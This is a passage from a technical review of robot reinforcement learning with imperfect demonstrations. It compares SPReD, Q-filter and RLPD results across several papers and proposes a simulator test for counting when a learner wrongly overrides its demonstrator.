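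Zhu and colleagues highlight a 14-fold improvement on two-block stacking, which is the improvement of SPReD-E over RLPD. SPReD-E succeeded about six times as often as the ensemble Q-filter, the strongest baseline on that task. They also write that both versions of SPReD outperform the baselines on all tasks, but their table has three exceptions: RLPD beat SPReD-P at sliding, and the ensemble Q-filter beat SPReD-P at turning a pen and SPReD-E at turning a block.

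The stacking demonstrations always succeeded, so the largest gains can't have come from rejecting failed attempts. More likely, the on-off filter wrongly overrode the demonstrator by discarding many good actions, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how often. Pushing is a better test of overriding a poor demonstrator because its demonstrations reached the goal only 20% of the time. Both versions of SPReD ended above 97%, and RLPD came close without any imitation loss.

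### The ensemble and the smooth weights

SPReD differs from the original Q-filter in having more critics and in replacing the on-off decision with a graded weight. Zhu and colleagues separated the two changes on the pick-and-place task:

| Rule for the cloning loss | Two critics | Ten critics |
|---|---|---|
| On-off filter | 60.8% | 68.8% |
| SPReD-P | 77.6% | 83.2% |
| SPReD-E | 15.2% | 88.8% |

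Replacing the Q-filter with SPReD-P adds 17 points with two critics and 14 with ten. Increasing the number of critics from two to ten adds 8 points for the Q-filter and 6 for SPReD-P. The smooth weight therefore contributes more than the extra critics on this task, although the comparison is not quite clean because the two-critic Q-filter judges actions by one critic while SPReD-P uses both. SPReD-E works only with ten critics.

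The relative contributions of the ensemble and smooth weights differ on other tasks. For turning a block, the ensemble raises the filter's result from 76.0% to 85.6%, and smooth weights add almost nothing. For stacking two blocks, the ensemble adds about 10 percentage points and smooth weights add another 70 or more.

A graded weight also needs a good estimate of uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues tried SPReD-P with two critics and measured their uncertainty with dropout, using 500 passes through each network. This version succeeded 60.0% of the time, no better than the on-off filter. Their ablations don't include a smooth weight that ignores uncertainty, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from measuring uncertainty and how much from avoiding abrupt switches.

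### When most of the demonstrations are random

Zhu and colleagues also varied the quality of the demonstrations on pushing and pick-and-place, using expert, noisy and very poor sets. On pick-and-place, the poorest set contained one expert attempt and 99 random ones, and about 6% of the attempts reached the goal. The paper presents the results as learning curves without exact figures.

With expert demonstrations, the Q-filter did reasonably well. It did much worse as the quality of the demonstrations fell, and with the poorest set it learned less than TD3, which had no demonstrations. RLPD didn't make full use of the expert demonstrations or fully ignore the poor ones. Both versions of SPReD performed about equally well at every level of quality, and the pushing results showed the same pattern.

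The learner with the Q-filter seems to have done worse with demonstrations than without because it imitated actions the filter should have rejected. Early in training, the filter decides more or less by chance, so perhaps half of the random actions pass, and each counts at full weight in the cloning loss. Because that loss is a squared distance, copying many random actions draws the actor towards their average, which may be hardly any movement. An arm that barely moves seldom touches the block, so the critic gets little experience to correct its ratings. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

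It doesn't explain why SPReD did so much better, because SPReD's critics trained on the same random recordings. SPReD-P also began by giving most of the random actions a weight of about 0.5, which on average has as much influence as a filter that passes half of them. The weights began to separate after about a million steps, and most then fell towards zero. SPReD's advantage may come from steadier gradients or from ten critics learning to recognize bad actions sooner. Counting the random actions that passed the Q-filter at each stage would help distinguish these explanations.

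In a related pushing test, Zhu and colleagues corrupted the reward, for example by turning 10% of the failure rewards into success rewards. The Q-filter failed to learn, while SPReD outperformed every baseline. The corruption did not affect the extra copies of each attempt that Hindsight Experience Replay creates, so part of the learner's experience still had correct rewards.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations sometimes slowed later learning on the most dexterous tasks, which suggests that SPReD still imitates some actions it should not. They add that the method may be sensitive to its settings, that very complex tasks may still need a lot of practice, and that they tested it only in simulation. On some delicate tasks with poor demonstrations, RLPD and the ensemble Q-filter were competitive with SPReD by the end of training.

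### Recordings by people

Human demonstrators make different mistakes from programs with added noise. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) introduced robomimic, a public collection of human recordings, and compared six offline algorithms on five simulated and three real tasks. On the human recordings, value-based methods often did worse than behavioral cloning. Recordings of competent people contain few alternative actions, which is also why DQfD needed its margin loss.

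In robomimic's multi-human sets, six operators of differing skill recorded 300 demonstrations of each task. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) still uses three of these sets for offline reinforcement learning: lifting a cube, moving a can into a bin and placing a nut on a peg. But the operators' faults are mild. *Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance* (2025) points out that even the recordings labeled "worse" all succeed. A learner that copied them perfectly would complete the task, perhaps slowly or clumsily, so copying their faults would barely affect its success rate.

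A learner can improve on these recordings without a critic. *Learning from the Best* (2026) ranks demonstrations by how smooth the movements are and trains an imitation policy on the smoothest ones. On most of the robomimic tasks it tested, training on the selected recordings matched or beat training on the full set, in some cases with a sixth of the data. On the tool-hanging task, using half of the demonstrations gave a result 8% better than using all of them. Zhu and colleagues did not compare against a simple selection rule like this, which would be a useful baseline for any method that uses a critic to reject demonstrated actions.

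More recent work on robomimic often starts from a cloned policy and improves it online. *QF3* (2026) compares several such methods on three tasks, with three runs each. One of them, OGPO, estimates each advantage with several critics. If the estimates all have the same sign, OGPO uses the one closest to zero, and otherwise it sets the advantage to zero. For example, estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 give an advantage of 0.1, while −0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 give zero.

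The other common source of human data is Adroit, a simulated hand that Rajeswaran and colleagues trained with 25 demonstrations per task. D4RL, a 2020 collection of datasets for offline learning, includes these demonstrations, as does the newer library Minari.

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, used Adroit data to test RLPD, which has no imitation loss or pre-training stage. RLPD draws half of each batch from the recordings, uses layer normalization, and trains ten critics so that it can learn many times from each new step without overfitting. The Adroit tasks were turning a pen, opening a door and moving a ball. The data for these tasks held 500 attempts, only 22 from people and the rest from a cloned policy.

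RLPD matched or beat the best earlier results, and its score on the door task was 2.5 times the previous best. When Ball and colleagues kept only the 22 human recordings, it still beat earlier methods that had the full data. With the same 22 recordings but no layer normalization, it made no progress on any of the three tasks. So a few good human recordings can be enough without an explicit rule for when to imitate, as long as the critic doesn't greatly overestimate the value of actions outside the data.

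The Adroit scores in this experiment measure how fast the hand finishes, instead of how often it succeeds. A person who turned the pen slowly to avoid dropping it would count as a worse demonstrator than one who hurried and happened not to drop it.

### Baselines with the same name

Ball and colleagues recommend checking three of RLPD's settings for each new kind of task: whether the target uses the lower of two critics' ratings, whether it rewards randomness, and how many layers the networks have. In their tests, using the lower rating hurt performance on a large maze and on a walking humanoid. Zhu and colleagues used the recommended settings and normalized RLPD's inputs, but they don't describe tuning it for each task. In their comparison, RLPD never succeeded at turning the egg or the pen, even though it had learned to turn a pen with the Adroit hand. A tuned version might have done better,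 but the goals and rewards differ, so the earlier success doesn't prove that the baseline was weak.

AWAC was at a clearer disadvantage because, as Zhu and colleagues explain, it was designed for about a million recorded steps, while their demonstrations contained about 5,000. Other papers change RLPD. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) runs it on robomimic with two critics, although Ball and colleagues use ten by default and found that two did worse on tasks with camera images.

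The Q-filter also varies between papers. Zhu and colleagues' version uses one critic. *APC-RL* (2026) compares the demonstrated action with one drawn at random from the learner's policy, so the same demonstrated action can pass the filter on one update and fail on the next even if the critic hasn't changed.

These differences make it hard to compare results across papers. On two-block stacking, Nair and colleagues reported 99% for their filtered learner, while the Q-filter in Zhu and colleagues' comparison reached 4.8%. The first figure is the best score at any point in training, and the second is the score after ten million steps. The loss may also have changed. Zhu and colleagues reuse the original weights but write the cloning loss as an average over 128 steps, whereas Nair and colleagues used a sum. If the code follows the formula, imitation has only 1/128 of its original strength. This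 wouldn't directly favor SPReD, which has the same weights, but the 4.8% does not come from a replication of the original method.

### Rankings that reverse

Results from two studies of simulated walking robots conflict on whether using demonstrations with a Q-filter is better than using none. The table shows total rewards without demonstrations, then with the filter.

| Robot | Liu and colleagues (2021) | Zhu and colleagues |
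|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,376, then 1,810 | 2,028, then 2,478 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,102, then 1,631 | 3,728, then 4,671 |
| Walker2d | 2,319, then 3,156 | 1,861, then 1,485 |

The two studies' results differ in direction for all three robots. Liu and colleagues trained for 750,000 steps and filtered a clone's predicted actions, while Zhu and colleagues measured rewards after 200,000 steps and filtered the recorded actions. For Ant and Walker2d, the differences in Zhu and colleagues' results are also smaller than the typical spread between runs. Across five walking robots, RLPD or AWAC led on three at 200,000 steps and SPReD led on two, although SPReD overtook both methods with more training.

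Sun, Van and colleagues (2026) found a much larger disadvantage for the Q-filter in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility*. Their simulated arm had already learned to reach a target past a small obstacle and had to adapt to a larger one. The arm used SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), an off-policy algorithm that also rewards some randomness in the actor's choices. Their own method uses a clone of the demonstrator to influence only the critic's targets, much as in IBRL, and adds no cloning loss to the actor.

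The next table shows how often the final policies succeeded, averaged over six runs. The last column gives results for two versions of Sun and colleagues' method.

| Demonstrations | SAC without them | Cloning loss | Q-filter | Clone in the targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts by an expert program | 100% | 100% | 83% | 100%, 100% |
| One poor attempt, repeated ten times | 100% | 0% | 17% | 83%, 100% |
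| Ten complete human attempts | 100% | 33% | 50% | 100%, 100% |
| Ten human attempts that stop short of the target | 100% | 17% | 0% | 100%, 83% |

The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each final policy either always succeeded or always failed. If so, the difference between 0% and 17% is a single run. The success rate over the last 100 training attempts is a finer measure. With the repeated poor attempt, the Q-filter succeeded 3.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for SAC without demonstrations.

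SAC needed little help because it started with a trained policy and more than a million steps of its own experience. The two methods with a cloning loss also took half of every batch from the demonstrations. For the repeated attempt, that meant drawing 128 samples from only 50 different steps. Sun and colleagues caution that their method kept demonstrations out of the critic's batches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cloning loss.

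Some of the baselines' failures may reflect poor tuning. When the demonstrations were human attempts that stopped short, training became unstable in 10 of the 12 runs with a cloning loss. The coefficient on the reward for randomness rose from about 0.04 to between 43 and 444, so this reward probably overwhelmed the reward for the task. A version that balanced the terms better might have rejected more of the poor actions.

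Which method did better also depended on the obstacle. When Sun and colleagues added a pillar and used scripted demonstrations, their method reached 83% and the unfiltered cloning loss reached 50%. When they replaced the original obstacle with a tall box, their method reached 17% and the cloning loss reached 100%.

### What the scores leave out

The demonstrations in these studies are imperfect in very different ways. Most of Zhu and colleagues' poorest demonstrations were random, robomimic's less skilled operators were clumsy but successful, and some of Sun and colleagues' recordings stopped before the target. *APC-RL* considers demonstrations that don't match the learner's task. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) adds random noise to the recorded states and actions, so the demonstrator may have acted well even though the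 record is wrong.

A method that handles one of these faults may fail on another. A random action usually makes no progress on the task, which gives a critic a strong signal once it has some experience. A slow but successful action is harder to judge, because a few unnecessary steps barely lower its value.

Most of these scores measure only reward or task success, so a learner still counts as successful if it drops a constraint missing from the reward, such as a gentle grip. Sun and colleagues also counted training attempts in which the gripper touched the wall or the obstacle. When the demonstrations were the human attempts that stopped short, the methods with a cloning loss averaged more than 1,300 attempts with contact out of 3,000, compared with 422 for SAC without demonstrations. But the reward already penalized getting too close to obstacles, so this count doesn't measure whether learners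 drop constraints missing from the reward.

*Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) measures both how often the learner succeeds and how closely its movements resemble human ones. A drop in the similarity score could mean that the learner has lost a careful habit or that it has found a harmless shortcut, so someone would still have to look at what had changed.

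Success rates also don't show how often an override was wrong. A learner can make a poor choice in a recorded state and recover later, or make a good one and fail for another reason. Zhu and colleagues plot how SPReD's weights change during training, but a low weight doesn't show that the demonstrated action was worse. In the test with 99 random attempts, they knew which steps came from the expert and could have reported the average weight on those steps separately. Such measurements are rare, but Qin and colleagues did check the weights on mistakes that annotators had marked.

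### Counting wrongful overrides

A simulator can return to exactly the same state many times, which makes it possible to test an override directly. Researchers could do this at several points during training:

1. Sample recorded states and find those where the learner's action differs from the demonstrated one by more than a set distance.
2. Restore one of these states, replay the demonstrator's next half second of commands, and let a fixed policy finish the task.
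3. Restore the same state and do the same with half a second of the learner's commands.
4. Repeat both versions many times and compare their success rates, along with any damage that the reward leaves out.
5. Count the override as wrongful if the demonstrator's commands did better by more than chance would explain, as justified if they did worse, and as undecided otherwise.

The arm receives fifty commands a second, and a single command would rarely change the outcome, so the test uses half a second of commands. Finishing the task with the learner's current policy matches the definition of a Q-value, but an unskilled learner can make a good demonstrated action look bad, as in the stalled tower. Repeating the test with a skilled policy would show which overrides are wrong only because of what the learner does next.

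The benchmark's designers could include missing constraints by recording a quantity that the learner never receives, such as the force on the block, and using demonstrators who keep it low. They could then flag an override as possibly wrongful if it raised both the success rate and this quantity. They would have to decide how much force outweighs a given gain in success.

The test is feasible in simulation. Distinguishing a 90% success rate from an 80% one takes about 200 attempts with each set of commands, so testing 100 overrides would take 40,000 attempts. If each attempt lasts 50 steps, that is two million steps, comparable to the one to ten million steps of practice in Zhu and colleagues' main comparison.

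Suppose two learners both complete the task 90% of the time. One overrides the demonstrator in 20 of 100 recorded states and is wrong in two of them, while the other overrides in 60 and is wrong in 24. Current benchmarks would rank them equally. Researchers could also count how often a learner is wrong to copy the demonstrator by running the same test in the states where it copies, with a stronger policy's commands in place of the learner's.

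Researchers cannot restore a physical robot's state exactly, so they would have to set up similar starting positions by hand and run more trials to separate the effect of an override from small differences in the setup.
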